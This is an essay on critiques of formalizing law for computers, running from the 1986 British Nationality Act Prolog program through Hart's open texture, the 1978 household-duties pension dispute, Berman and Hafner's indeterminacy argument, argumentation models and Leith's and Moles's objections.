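# Critiques of computational legal reasoning in AI and Law

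## Writing a statute as a program: the British Nationality Act

AI and Law is a research field that builds computer models of legal reasoning. Since the 1980s, its researchers have tried to make computers apply legal rules to facts, and critics inside and outside the field have argued that law is ill-suited to this. Much of the work depends on formalization, which means restating a legal text in a language exact enough for a computer to draw conclusions from it. Formalization can produce a legal expert system, a program that applies stored legal rules or expert knowledge to facts a user supplies.

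In the best-known project of this kind, computer scientists at Imperial College in London turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes their method and the difficulties they met. The Act had introduced several new classes of citizenship and was controversial at the time, and the group hoped that formalizing its definitions might clarify the dispute. They also chose it because it was an easy case, since it was relatively self-contained and had no case law when they began in the summer of 1983.

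### Section 1(1) and the case of Peter

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "A if B and C" that a computer can run to prove, or fail to prove, A. The group wrote theirs in Prolog, a programming language built on such rules. Here is the Act's opening provision beside the rule they eventually settled on, where x and z stand for any person and y for any date.

| Section 1(1) of the Act | The rule |
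|---|---|
| "shall be a British citizen" | x acquires British citizenship on date y by sect. 1.1 |
| "A person born in the United Kingdom" | if x was born in the U.K. |
| "after commencement" | and x was born on date y, and y is after or on commencement |
| "if at the time of birth his father or mother is" | and x has a parent who qualifies under 1.1 on date y |
| "(a) a British citizen; or (b) settled in the United Kingdom" | (two further rules) z qualifies if z is a British citizen on date y; z qualifies if z is settled in the U.K. on date y |

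The program needs rules even for common knowledge, so two more lines specify that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent.

Prolog works backwards from a conclusion, trying to prove each of its conditions in turn and prompting the user for any information the rules cannot supply. The published example tests whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter was born after the Act came into force on 1 January 1983, so he meets the date condition, and the program next looks for a qualifying parent. The user names William as the father and enters that he was born in the United Kingdom in 1952, was alive when Peter was born, and on 31 December 1982 was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. Section 11(1) made such people British citizens when the Act came into force,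 so William qualifies. After checking that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship, the program confirms that he is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question and "how" to see the proof.

The proof about Peter is reliable only if the user correctly answers whether William had the right of abode. That answer is itself a legal conclusion under a different statute, the 1971 Act. Sergot and colleagues list it as a question for a human expert or for a separate formalization of that Act.

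Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The pages she left out dealt mostly with amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules, but they had not yet run the whole Act when they published. Sadri averaged roughly a page per working day. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) cite anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can encode at most four or five pages a day, so encoding by hand is still slow.

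### The abandoned infant

The word "not" caused the worst technical trouble. Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions separately, and the group handled exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every way of proving it has failed. If the program cannot prove that an exception covers William, it proceeds as though none does. This is safe only under the closed-world assumption that whatever is not known to be true is false. The group accepted that this assumption can fail in law, where it is "notoriously difficult" to find every provision that bears on a case.

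The method gives the wrong answer in section 1(2), which covers newborns found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such an infant as born in the country after commencement, to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. A natural translation makes the infant a citizen if it is *not* the case that the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If nobody knows who the parents are and both "nots" mean negation as failure, this rule does not make the infant a citizen.

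1. The program tries to prove that the infant has a qualifying parent. It has no parents to examine, so the attempt fails.
2. Because the attempt failed, the program accepts the inner statement, "the infant was not born to a qualifying parent".
3. The outer "not" holds only if the program is unable to prove that inner statement. It has just proved it, so the outer "not" fails.
4. The rule therefore does not apply, and the infant gets no citizenship under section 1(2).

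This is the opposite of what the Act provides, since nobody has shown "the contrary" about parents whom nobody can identify. If both "nots" have their ordinary logical meaning, they cancel out, and the program again requires proof of a qualifying parent, which a foundling cannot offer. The section needs one "not" that means "not proved" and one with the ordinary logical meaning, so that citizenship follows if nobody has proved that the parentage condition is false. Prolog had no ordinary logical negation, and theorem provers that had it were much less efficient.

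The group fixed this by restating the inner statement as a positive test. An infant was not born to a qualifying parent if one man is the father, one woman is the mother, and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the test cannot succeed, so the outer "not" holds and the infant is a citizen. But when both parents are known, the program has to establish that each was neither a citizen nor settled, and doing that from the rules would mean working through every possibility in the Act. The group judged this impractical and had the user supply the answer instead, which they called "not entirely satisfactory" but reasonable for most practical purposes.

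Working through the clause also revealed gaps in the statute. If the parents are identified later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its earlier conclusion, and the drafters seem not to have foreseen this. The section also does not fix the date on which a foundling becomes a citizen. The programmers thought the wording pointed to the date of birth, but they made a small legal decision for convenience and used the date of discovery, because the date of birth is unlikely to be known exactly.

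### Hypotheticals, discretion and vague terms

Some clauses depend on what would have happened. One covers a person who became a citizen by descent "or would have done so but for his having died" or having renounced citizenship. The group's logic has no natural way to express this. They treated the phrase as a drafter's shorthand and wrote it out as two sets of rules, one for people alive when the Act took effect and one for people who had died by then but otherwise met the conditions. They found the work "extremely tedious". They thought the main difficulty was discovering what the drafter had intended, which no choice of logic settles.

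Ministerial discretion was simpler to encode than it looked. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, treat a reference to twelve months as six years. The group wrote one rule for the standard case and a second for the six-year period, with the added condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. The second rule requires a decision but doesn't specify how to make it.

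They treated vague terms similarly. The Act contains undefined phrases such as "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treats each one as satisfied and adds it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The authors knew that they could add rules of thumb from past cases but deliberately left them out. It helped that such phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail in this Act, beneath concrete questions about dates, places and parents. A program like this would have little to compute if the statute had a vague term at its centre. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an outside assessment of the program, adds that only courts and tribunals can settle such terms with authority, so an answer that rests on the user's own reading may have no legal effect. Legal theorists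 call a deeper form of this problem "open texture", in which a general term that is clear in ordinary cases has no settled application in a new one.

### Trial and error

Sadri repeatedly found that rules written early were wrong in light of later sections. Section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2), so a rule concluding that someone is a citizen also had to record under which section and from when. Section 50(9) makes a man the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Parenthood therefore needed a date as well, and every rule that mentioned a parent had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

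"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" admits that this would be bad practice in ordinary programming, where one starts from a correct specification and derives the program from it. The paper argues that a formalized statute is itself more like a specification, or a set of mathematical axioms. Mathematicians can prove that a theorem follows from axioms, but they have no comparably rigorous way to justify the axioms. This seems right, and it limits what the logic can guarantee. Prolog can establish that Peter's citizenship follows from the rules, but whether the rules match the Act depends on how somebody reads the Act.

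The program's later reputation is grander than what its authors claimed for it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models handle nested exceptions, presents the 1986 article as proof that statutes can be "faithfully encoded" and condenses its result to "legislation is logic, and logic can be executed". Sergot and colleagues wrote that they had not tackled the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", that they had run only a limited number of tests, and that they had never meant to build a fully functional system. Their positive claims were that Prolog suits a large class of rules and regulations, that the encoded rules can stay close to the statute's own wording, and that formalizing a draft can expose ambiguity before it becomes law. They also thought that legislation spares the programmer the usual bottleneck in building expert systems, which is getting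 the knowledge out of an expert's head, because the law is already written down. (Philip Leith's attack on the program went for that picture of law itself.)

They found less imprecision and ambiguity than they had expected, and where it existed they could usually identify the intended meaning "with little difficulty". But a single student did the translation, and one reader's confidence is weak evidence that a second reader would have written the same rules.

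### Several coders, one law

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, a task that looks far easier than programming nationality law. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The speeds and limits were exact, but the programmers differed over what counts as one offence. That question hardly arises for an officer with a speed gun, but a programmer working with a continuous stream of readings has to answer it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that some of the variation also came from whether programmers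 followed the letter of the law, ticketing every violation, or its intent, tolerating minor ones. When asked afterwards whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all the programmers said no except one, who would do so if she had a secret exception for herself.

None of these people had legal training, but bringing in lawyers may not be enough, because lawyers diverge too. Escher, Bilik and colleagues, in *Code-ifying the Law*, do blame divides between the disciplines for flawed legal software, which has cut off children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people. But three legally trained research assistants in Australia still diverged when they encoded parts of that country's Copyright Act in late 2020. In the first week they worked separately on four exceptions to infringement. In the second they encoded three other sections, after a two-hour meeting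 to agree on the basic terms for their rules. Measured as the share of items that two coders had in common, agreement on terms averaged 4 per cent in the first week and 58 per cent in the second. Agreement on whole rules rose from zero to 1 per cent. Tidying up names, tenses and formatting afterwards raised the second week's figures to 85 per cent for terms and 39 per cent for rules.

These scores exaggerate the legal disagreement. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another splits it in two, they are counted as differing even though they have encoded the same law. The sample is also tiny, and the sections changed between the weeks. But some of the choices were substantive. One coder merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court has considered research and study separately. The coders also differed over a list of matters to which a decision-maker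 "shall" have regard, which one of them wrote as plain statements with no obligation attached. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, reads the experiment as showing that coders diverge unless they first agree on key terms. Agreeing on terms makes the coders consistent with one another, but they could still share a mistake.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoid the counting problem by comparing decisions instead of wording. They had nine language models each formalize ten provisions of European Union law, then used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough structure in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. The most striking split concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and a system, sold to police forces, that sorts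 people by race from their facial geometry. Four models read an exception that mentions law enforcement as exempting any police use, so their rules allowed the system. Four others also required that the data be lawfully acquired, and their rules prohibited it. Commentators on the Act disagree about the same clause. Other splits came from plain errors. In a provision on unfair contract terms, one model joined two conditions with "and" where either was enough. The models saw only the text of each article, without guidance or case law, and Vernie and Grabmair had picked provisions complex enough to force interpretive choices. The rate of disagreement is therefore probably higher than careful lawyers would produce on ordinary provisions. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every version shares.

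Disagreements like these can decide who holds office. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies three algorithmic readings of Italy's electoral law to the votes cast in the 2022 general election. Under one reading, reversing the order in which the constituencies are processed replaces six deputies with six others.

Bae checked an encoding against company reports rather than against another encoding. Korean law let firms that had counted as small or medium-sized under old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018, and it is contested whether those above the new ceilings then got a further three years' grace. Bae encoded the reading without the grace period and compared the program's answers with 10,901 yearly statements from listed companies' annual reports. The two readings gave different answers in 189 of these, and the companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130. This favours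 Bae's reading but doesn't settle the matter, because the statements record how firms applied the rule, and a court might apply it differently. Bae also objects that the answer key for a legal program usually comes from someone who has interpreted the same statute, so a program that repeats that person's interpretation scores well even if the interpretation is wrong. Sergot and colleagues tried their program on various real and hypothetical people, but reported no independent record to check its answers against.

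## Open texture and indeterminacy: Hart, Berman and Hafner

The British Nationality Act program left its user to judge how vague terms applied. How large a gap this leaves depends on how often legal rules call for such judgements. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argued that no amount of careful drafting can remove the need for them. Hart wrote long before legal expert systems existed, but their critics have long relied on his argument.

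### Vehicles in the park

Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates has some of a car's features and lacks others. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

In the core, a person applies the rule by deduction: no vehicles may enter, this car is a vehicle, so it may not enter. In the penumbra, a person first has to decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle, and there are reasons on both sides. Hart thought people decide this by asking whether the new case resembles the plain one closely enough in relevant respects. The answer is "in effect a choice", though it need not be arbitrary. Canons of interpretation reduce the doubt but don't end it, because they are also general rules whose words need interpreting.

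A longer and more detailed rule would not solve this. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Hart's example is a child's electric toy car. The park rule's drafters had chosen quiet over motor traffic, but they had never weighed quiet against children's pleasure. They could still force certainty by picking a few features of the plain case and applying the rule to whatever has them. Hart called this formalism and objected that it settles future cases "in the dark". A programmer who gives "vehicle" a complete definition does the same.

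Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads this as mainly a policy argument about how people ought to apply rules, and only secondarily as one about language. If he is right, Hart's point is harder for formalizers to escape. An artificial language with perfectly sharp terms would remove the fuzziness of English, but its users would still be deciding whether the rule covers toy cars before anyone had thought about them.

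Hart was no sceptic about rules. He thought that most of the law's work consists of guiding people by rules they can apply for themselves, and that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. For a programmer this is half encouraging, since deduction works in the core. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted even that. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's reply, in which the vehicle is a truck "in perfect working order" that serves as a memorial. It is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for. (Philip Leith later attacked the core on other grounds.)

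The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who was writing in 1945 about whether observation can ever conclusively verify a statement. People use the word "gold" without hesitation, but they would not know what to say about a metal that reacted like gold and gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann argued that no definition covers every such possibility. Bix notes that Waismann had bizarre hypotheticals in mind, whereas Hart expected doubtful cases to keep arising in ordinary life.

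### The household-duties test

A British welfare benefit from the 1970s helps distinguish open texture from vagueness, from discretion that drafters grant on purpose, and from indeterminacy, where accepted legal reasoning supports more than one outcome.

From November 1977 the government paid a pension to married women who were incapable both of paid work and of "normal household duties". Ministers did not want to confine it to women who were nearly helpless, so a regulation required only that a claimant be incapable of these duties "to any substantial extent". The minister, Alfred Morris, told the Commons that adjudicators had decided more than 60,000 claims by considering both what a woman could not do and what she could (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 November 1978 vol 958 cc1205-16*, 1978). On 8 September 1978 a tribunal of national insurance commissioners, whose rulings bound the adjudicators,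 held that a woman qualified if what she could not do was substantial, however much else she could do.

The two readings group the words differently. To see the effect, let *c* be the share of her duties a woman can do and *s* the share that counts as substantial.

- On the adjudicators' reading, she qualifies if she cannot do a substantial part: *c* < *s*.
- On the commissioners' reading, she qualifies if there is a substantial part she cannot do: 1 − *c* ≥ *s*.

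If *s* is 30 per cent, a woman who can do 60 per cent of the work gets a pension on the commissioners' reading but not on the adjudicators'. If *s* is 50 per cent, the readings differ only for a woman who can do exactly half. Nobody measures housework this way, but the arithmetic explains a complaint by Lord Wells-Pestell, who answered for the government in Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1978 vol 396 cc976-80* (1978). He said that on the tribunal's view "substantial" could be "anything less than 50 per cent".

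The sentence was indeterminate, because competent people using accepted methods had read it in two ways and an authority had to choose between them. The government did not accept the choice. The benefit cost £23 million a year, and Morris, in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 November 1978 vol 957 c95W* (1978), warned that the ruling might have increased this "by twice as much or more". An amendment that took effect on 13 September, five days after the ruling, settled which reading applied. Its Northern Ireland version, *The Social Security (Non-Contributory Invalidity Pension) (Amendment) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1978* (Department of Health and Social Services for Northern Ireland, 1978), adds that a woman does not count as incapable if she can perform the duties "to any substantial extent".

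It did not reduce the vagueness, because "substantial" still had no figure attached. Catherine Thompson, who had lost an arm, could do the ironing, but it took her a whole day. The first adjudicator and a local tribunal both found her capable of normal household duties. A commissioner later refused her claim on the separate ground that she could do paid work. Parliament could have removed this kind of doubt by specifying a percentage or a list of tasks, though the rule would then have been somewhat less fair.

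The amended text also covers a woman who "cannot reasonably be expected to" perform the duties. Drafters who write "reasonably" deliberately leave the balance to whoever decides the claim. Hart described the legal duty to take reasonable care in the same way: circumstances vary too much for a list of required actions, so the law sets a standard and lets courts fill it in.

To illustrate open texture, suppose a claimant today has a household robot that cooks and cleans when she tells it to. The regulation disregards duties she can manage only with substantial help from "another person", but a robot is not a person, so it is unclear whether she is performing her household duties. The word "perform" was clear enough in 1978, when this question did not arise. Defining "substantial" as a percentage would not settle the question, and a new clause about robots would settle it only for robots. Vitaly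 Ogleznev, a philosopher at Tomsk State University, likewise argues that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

The expensive dispute in 1978 was about how the words fit together. To encode the regulation, a programmer would have had to choose one of the two formulas above, and she could not have used logic to decide between them.

### The home buyer and the broker

Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, both at Northeastern University, made a broader criticism in their 1987 paper "Indeterminacy: A Challenge to Logic-Based Models of Legal Reasoning". They restated it in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis* (1989), arguing that no rule-based model, "however complex", can explain legal decisions, because the people who make them also modify rules, choose among competing rules and create new ones.

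In their example, a man asks a broker whether a house has water problems. The broker truthfully answers, "Not to my knowledge," and the man buys the house for $150,000. A few weeks later a storm floods the basement, and preventing another flood will cost more than $20,000. Under traditional fraud principles the broker is liable only if he knew his statement was false, so the buyer loses. A more modern rule requires the broker to carry out "a reasonably competent and diligent inspection". Somebody then has to decide what a competent inspection of this house would have involved, quite possibly after hearing experts for each side.

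The lawyers cannot be sure which rule the court will apply. A court could reasonably hold brokers liable only when they lie. It could also reasonably hold them liable for careless statements, since brokers can spot defects that buyers miss and can spread the losses over all their customers. Accepted legal reasoning therefore supports either side. Lawyers still have to advise their clients, and Berman and Hafner's next premise is that they do so by judging how decision makers will apply the rules to the facts, rather than by what the rules "say". They conclude that programs which treat law as a set of abstract rules will do little to relieve the courts, because such programs leave out what litigators work with.

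The premise about legal reasoning holds for this dispute, but Berman and Hafner had picked an area of law that was changing. They say a lawyer fifty years earlier could have given the buyer a straightforward answer. One example cannot show how much of the law is this unsettled. The premise about lawyers fits someone weighing a settlement offer better than it fits an official who has to decide a claim. Hart had made a similar point with a game in which the scorer's ruling is final. The scorer's job is still to apply the scoring rule, and predicting his own ruling would not help him. Berman and Hafner concede that a logic-based system could help an administrator establish that a claimant has reached 65, though not whether an illness caused a disability that qualifies for compensation.

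They were critics from within the field. Hafner's doctoral thesis, finished in 1978, was itself a computer model of legal knowledge, and the 1989 article proposes expert systems that predict what a case is worth. It borrows its method from Peterson and Waterman, who had interviewed lawyers and insurance claims adjusters about how they value product liability claims. Some of the sample rules would look odd in a statute. One raises a "sympathy factor" by 10 per cent of the loss if the buyer has never bought a home before, and another does the same if the broker belongs to a national chain. A more general model then multiplies five estimates:

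| Estimate | Value for the home buyer |
|---|---|
| Loss | $30,000 |
| Probability that the buyer wins | 0.8 |
| Share left after deducting 0.3 for the buyer's own carelessness | 0.7 |
| Character of the parties, lawyers and judge | 1.1 |
| Timing and strategy | 0.9 |
| Predicted value of the case | $16,632 |

The weak point is the 0.8. It covers the chance that a court will adopt the newer rule and find the inspection inadequate, which is the point in doubt. An expert has to supply the figure, so the program quantifies the uncertainty without resolving it. Past decisions are not a safe guide either. A system built from the 60,000 household-duties decisions would have predicted the adjudicators' reading with great confidence until 8 September 1978.

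A prediction may be accurate without giving a legal reason for a decision. In *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, Bench-Capon (1989) imagines a program that infers travellers' citizenship from their accent, dress and bearing. Officials could not use it to apply nationality law, however often it was right, because accent has no legal force. By the same reasoning, a buyer's lawyer can use the sympathy factor in negotiation but cannot cite it to a judge.

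Berman and Hafner also saw a danger if prediction systems succeeded. Predictions come from experts who litigate, so if every litigant accepted the computer's figure, the experts would have nothing new to learn from, "leaving the law frozen". They thought this unlikely because some people would find the figure unsatisfactory. A home buyer, for example, might refuse it in the hope that courts were moving towards consumer protection. Berman and Hafner also proposed systems to advise judges on sentencing, but agreed with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that computers ought not to make judicial decisions.

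### Programs that argue both sides

Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot, who was one of the British Nationality Act programmers, had begun work on open-textured terms by 1985. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon recalls their approach using the example of an invented benefit for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". Their program would hold reasons for and against applying the term, derive every argument it could on each side, and let the user pick the better one. They refused to replace the term with something measurable, such as the size of the heating bill, because a court might not agree. They also rejected fuzzy logic and probabilities, whose precision they called "spurious".

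Such rules help, but they don't settle every case. UK social security law allows a late claim if the claimant shows "good cause". Under the case law, an illness that confines the claimant to the house is good cause, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to post the form. In Bench-Capon's illustration, the cases might establish that a twelve-year-old could be expected to post it and a three-year-old could not, which would leave open the case of a claimant who lives with a six-year-old.

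Anne Gardner's program, published in 1987, tried to separate easy questions from hard ones. It treated a question as hard when the case depended on a term that competing rules defined differently. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, object that the sorting is itself difficult and that much of the essence of legal reasoning lies in the hard cases. The household-duties test supports their objection. A program that held only the adjudicators' reading would have marked claims as easy on the point where the commissioners overruled that reading. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* makes the general point that a fully automatic system can defend only the interpretations its programmers anticipated. Gardner herself, in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, lists argument over the logical structure of rules among the matters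 that computer models had neglected.

Other researchers turned from rules to precedents. HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, compared trade secret disputes along "dimensions", such as how many outsiders the owner had told. Telling more people weakened the owner's claim. The program generated arguments in three steps, in which one side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side answers. This looks much more like lawyers' work than proving Peter's citizenship does. But Bench-Capon observes that HYPO and its successor CATO only present the arguments, and the user has to judge which a court would accept.

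Logicians replied with defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. Prakken (2006), in *AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes*, writes that Berman and Hafner's criticism of logic "was not justified", because logical methods also work when there are arguments for opposite conclusions. His example is whether "personal data" in Dutch law includes email addresses. The argument for including them is that privacy law could then be used against spam, and the argument against is that the courts would fill up with litigation. An argumentation model records which argument attacks which, compares their strength and works out which survive. It can also revive a defeated argument if a third one defeats its attacker.

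This answers the claim that logic cannot represent legal disagreement. Whether it answers the rest of the objection depends on where the relative strengths of the arguments come from. If two arguments attack each other and neither is stronger, the model finds both positions defensible and does not choose between them. Prakken's earlier work offered three tie-breakers, which prefer the more specific law, the more recent and the more authoritative. None of them settles the household-duties dispute, because both readings come from the same sentence of the same regulation. Authority favours the commissioners' reading only after they have ruled, and recency favours the government's only after it has amended the text, so in both cases someone has to choose a reading before the tie-breaker can apply.

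### *Pierson v Post* and the purposes of rules

Berman and Hafner also addressed this problem in a 1993 paper about the purposes that rules serve, which they called the "missing link" in reasoning from cases. In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon reconstructs their approach from three cases that American law students often study.

| Case | Facts | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
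|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v Post* | Post was chasing a fox with hounds; Pierson killed it and took it | (none) | not yet caught; open land | defendant |
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* | Keeble lured wild ducks to his pond to sell them; Hickeringill scared them off with guns | his livelihood; his own land | not yet caught | plaintiff |
| *Young v Hitchens* | Young had almost closed his net round some fish; Hitchens slipped in and took them | his livelihood | not yet caught; open water; a business competitor | defendant |

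Suppose *Young v Hitchens* is still undecided. Hitchens cites *Pierson*. Young answers that he, unlike Post, was earning a living, and cites *Keeble*. Hitchens replies that Keeble owned the pond and faced malice, not competition. A HYPO-style program can then make no further arguments. Bench-Capon shows that rules with priorities do not resolve the case either. A rule that favours people earning their living conflicts with one that favours competitors in open water when the catch is still free, and the earlier cases are consistent with ranking either rule higher.

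The judges' reasons are more helpful in deciding *Young*. The court in *Pierson* wanted certainty and feared that a right based on mere pursuit would be "a fertile source of quarrels". The court in *Keeble* wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets. In *Young*, the markets get the same fish whoever lands them, so the aim of encouraging the trade favours neither man. The need for certainty favours Hitchens, who won.

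Bench-Capon knew the result when he ranked the purposes, and he grants that other rankings also fit the decisions. Livingston, the dissenting judge in *Pierson*, thought fox hunting useful enough to deserve the law's protection, so a court that shared his priorities could have found for Post on the same facts.

Later models represent this disagreement. Bench-Capon describes value-based argumentation frameworks, which attach a purpose to each argument. An attack fails for any audience that prefers the attacked argument's purpose to the attacker's, so Livingston and Tompkins, who wrote for the majority, can reach different results from the same set of arguments. A further extension lets arguments attack other attacks, so the ranking of purposes can also be disputed. A later court can then cite *Pierson* as its reason for ranking clarity above social usefulness, whereas the judges in *Pierson*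 had no such precedent and split.

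## The objection that law is not a set of rules: Leith and Moles

Even a model that ranks the purposes behind legal rules starts from the rules. Philip Leith, who began a doctorate on legal expert systems around 1981, came to think this was the mistake. His *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986) attacked the use of logic programming in law, of which the British Nationality Act program was the leading example. His dissertation had dismissed logic programming in a page or two. The examiners, one of whom was keen on Prolog, asked for more, and Leith published the expanded critique as the 1986 article. By then he had moved to a law school, where his colleagues included Robert Moles and several other critics of Hart.

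Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, went over the argument again with evidence he had gathered since. It contains five claims:

- The "if" of logic misrepresents the conditionals in statutes.
- Hart's core of agreed law is a myth.
- Law takes shape in a contest between two sides, so no settled version exists to be encoded.
- Lawyers need procedure and a feel for the facts more than they need rules.
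- Hardly anyone used the systems.

Sergot and colleagues said in 1986 that they were not simulating legal reasoning, but members of the group had earlier made stronger claims. Leith quotes Sergot's 1982 statement that law written in suitable logic "can function as a program which interprets the law". He also quotes Robert Kowalski, the group's leader, who wrote in 1980 that only first-order predicate logic, a standard form of mathematical logic, was suitable for representing information.

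### The meaning of "if"

Leith mistakenly calls the conditionals in the nationality program "counterfactuals" and says that a counterfactual is simply logical implication. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if the facts had been different, and Sergot and colleagues used the word only for clauses of that kind in the Act. The rule that makes Peter a citizen is an ordinary conditional.

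The objection rests on a real difficulty. In elementary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, whatever B is. "If Napoleon was born in Peru, he was a British citizen" is then true merely because Napoleon was not born in Peru, but nobody would accept it as a statement of nationality law. Leith cites the philosopher Susan Haack, who reports P. F. Strawson's view that it is "definitely wrong" to read the logician's symbol as "if".

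The oddity does little harm in a Prolog program, however, because the program never tests whether a conditional is true. It takes its rules as given and draws a conclusion once it has proved every condition, which is sound on both the everyday and the logician's reading of "if". The program's "if" departs further from English where it relies on negation as failure, but the programmers had pointed out that danger themselves. Leith's example is also a rule that they had labelled a "first approximation" and replaced three pages later.

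Kowalski came to see a more serious gap. In his memoir, *A Short Story of My Life and Work* (revised in 2015), Kowalski (2002) recalls his surprise in the 1990s at finding logic programming "much more restricted" as a model of reasoning than he had thought. He had to add prohibitions and obligations, among other things. The form "A if B and C" suits a clause that defines who is a citizen, but it is less suited to one that orders somebody to do something. People can disobey, so a program cannot conclude that William has registered from "William must register". The nationality group's experiment barely tested this, because the group had chosen a statute made up largely of definitions.

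### What barristers need to know

According to Leith, Hart built his career on the view that most law is well agreed. British law schools of the early 1980s taught law in that spirit, and Leith thinks this is why so many lawyers welcomed expert systems. His evidence that practice is different comes from interviews with barristers that he and John Morison did for their book *The Barrister's World*.

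One barrister told Leith and Morison that you need to know the substantive law, but that fancy arguments will not help "if the guy is lying". The same barrister said that courts list three days' work for one day, and that judges get "pretty damn sick" of an advocate who turns up daily with five or six authorities. Another, who did licensing work, never went to court without the standard reference book. Breweries had money at stake and would argue every tiny point, and previous cases had defined "every single word of the statute". A third thought the judge made a difference in all but a very few clear cases. Leith and Morison concluded that barristers valued knowing procedure above knowing substantive law, because they used procedure to get something done for a client.

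Interviews like these are good evidence of what barristers find useful and how they explain winning and losing. They are much weaker evidence about law in general, because people mostly hire a barrister when something is already in dispute. A child born in London to two British citizens, for example, doesn't need a barrister to establish citizenship. Leith also prints three passages without saying how many of the barristers agreed with them. The remark about judges may well be right, but checking it would require comparing how different judges decide similar cases.

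The interviews are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the law has no agreed core. The first barrister describes courts that have no patience for authorities, where the fight is over facts. That is roughly what one would expect if most of the law in those cases were settled. If the law were open in every case, advocates would spend their days arguing about it and judges would have to listen. Licensing is the exception, which the barrister explains by saying that the parties can afford to contest every word. This suggests that the size of the core depends partly on how much money is at stake. The legally trained coders who diverged over the Australian Copyright Act are better evidence for Leith than the barristers are, because nobody was paying them to disagree.

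Leith illustrates the contest between two sides by picturing two litigants in court, each waving a printout showing him as the winner. This is a fair criticism of a program that returns a single answer, but it has less force against argumentation models, which set out the case for both sides.

His point about procedure and facts seems correct, though it bears more on a program's usefulness than on its accuracy. The user tells the nationality program whether William was born in the United Kingdom, and the program treats the answer as true. An advocate's skill may lie in finding out whether it is. But much of procedure also consists of rules about steps and deadlines, which are easier to encode than "reasonable excuse". Informal knowledge, such as which judge dislikes long citations, is harder to encode.

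### Moles and the judge's assent

Moles made a related attack in *Definition and Rule in Legal Theory* (1987), a book largely about Hart. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (knowledge-based systems), sums up the objection as "Law is not rules". Moles saw deciding a case as "a process of complex negotiation" that considers everything that matters at the time, above all the consequences of the decision. He rejected the idea that rules "can be applied without further judgement" or "in an all or nothing fashion", and he thought computer scientists had joined theorists in Hart's tradition on "a dangerous road". This criticism is harsh on Hart, who held that people have to choose in doubtful cases.

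Replying first about law, Bench-Capon accepted that judges sometimes decide against previously accepted rules, and that they may be right to, but he denied that this leaves deduction with no role. He had worked for the Department of Health and Social Security, where the people preparing legislation knew they could not foresee every case. They fixed some conditions firmly, such as age and residence, and left others loose so that adjudicators could do justice. He gave the household-duties test as an example of a condition that turned out to be too loose.

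The example supports Moles's argument more than Bench-Capon allows. Bench-Capon describes the claimants as incapable of "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". Most readers would take those words in the commissioners' sense, which the amended regulation excluded. Though a former insider, he changed the condition's meaning by restating it in a few words, so judgement was involved before anyone applied the rule to a claimant.

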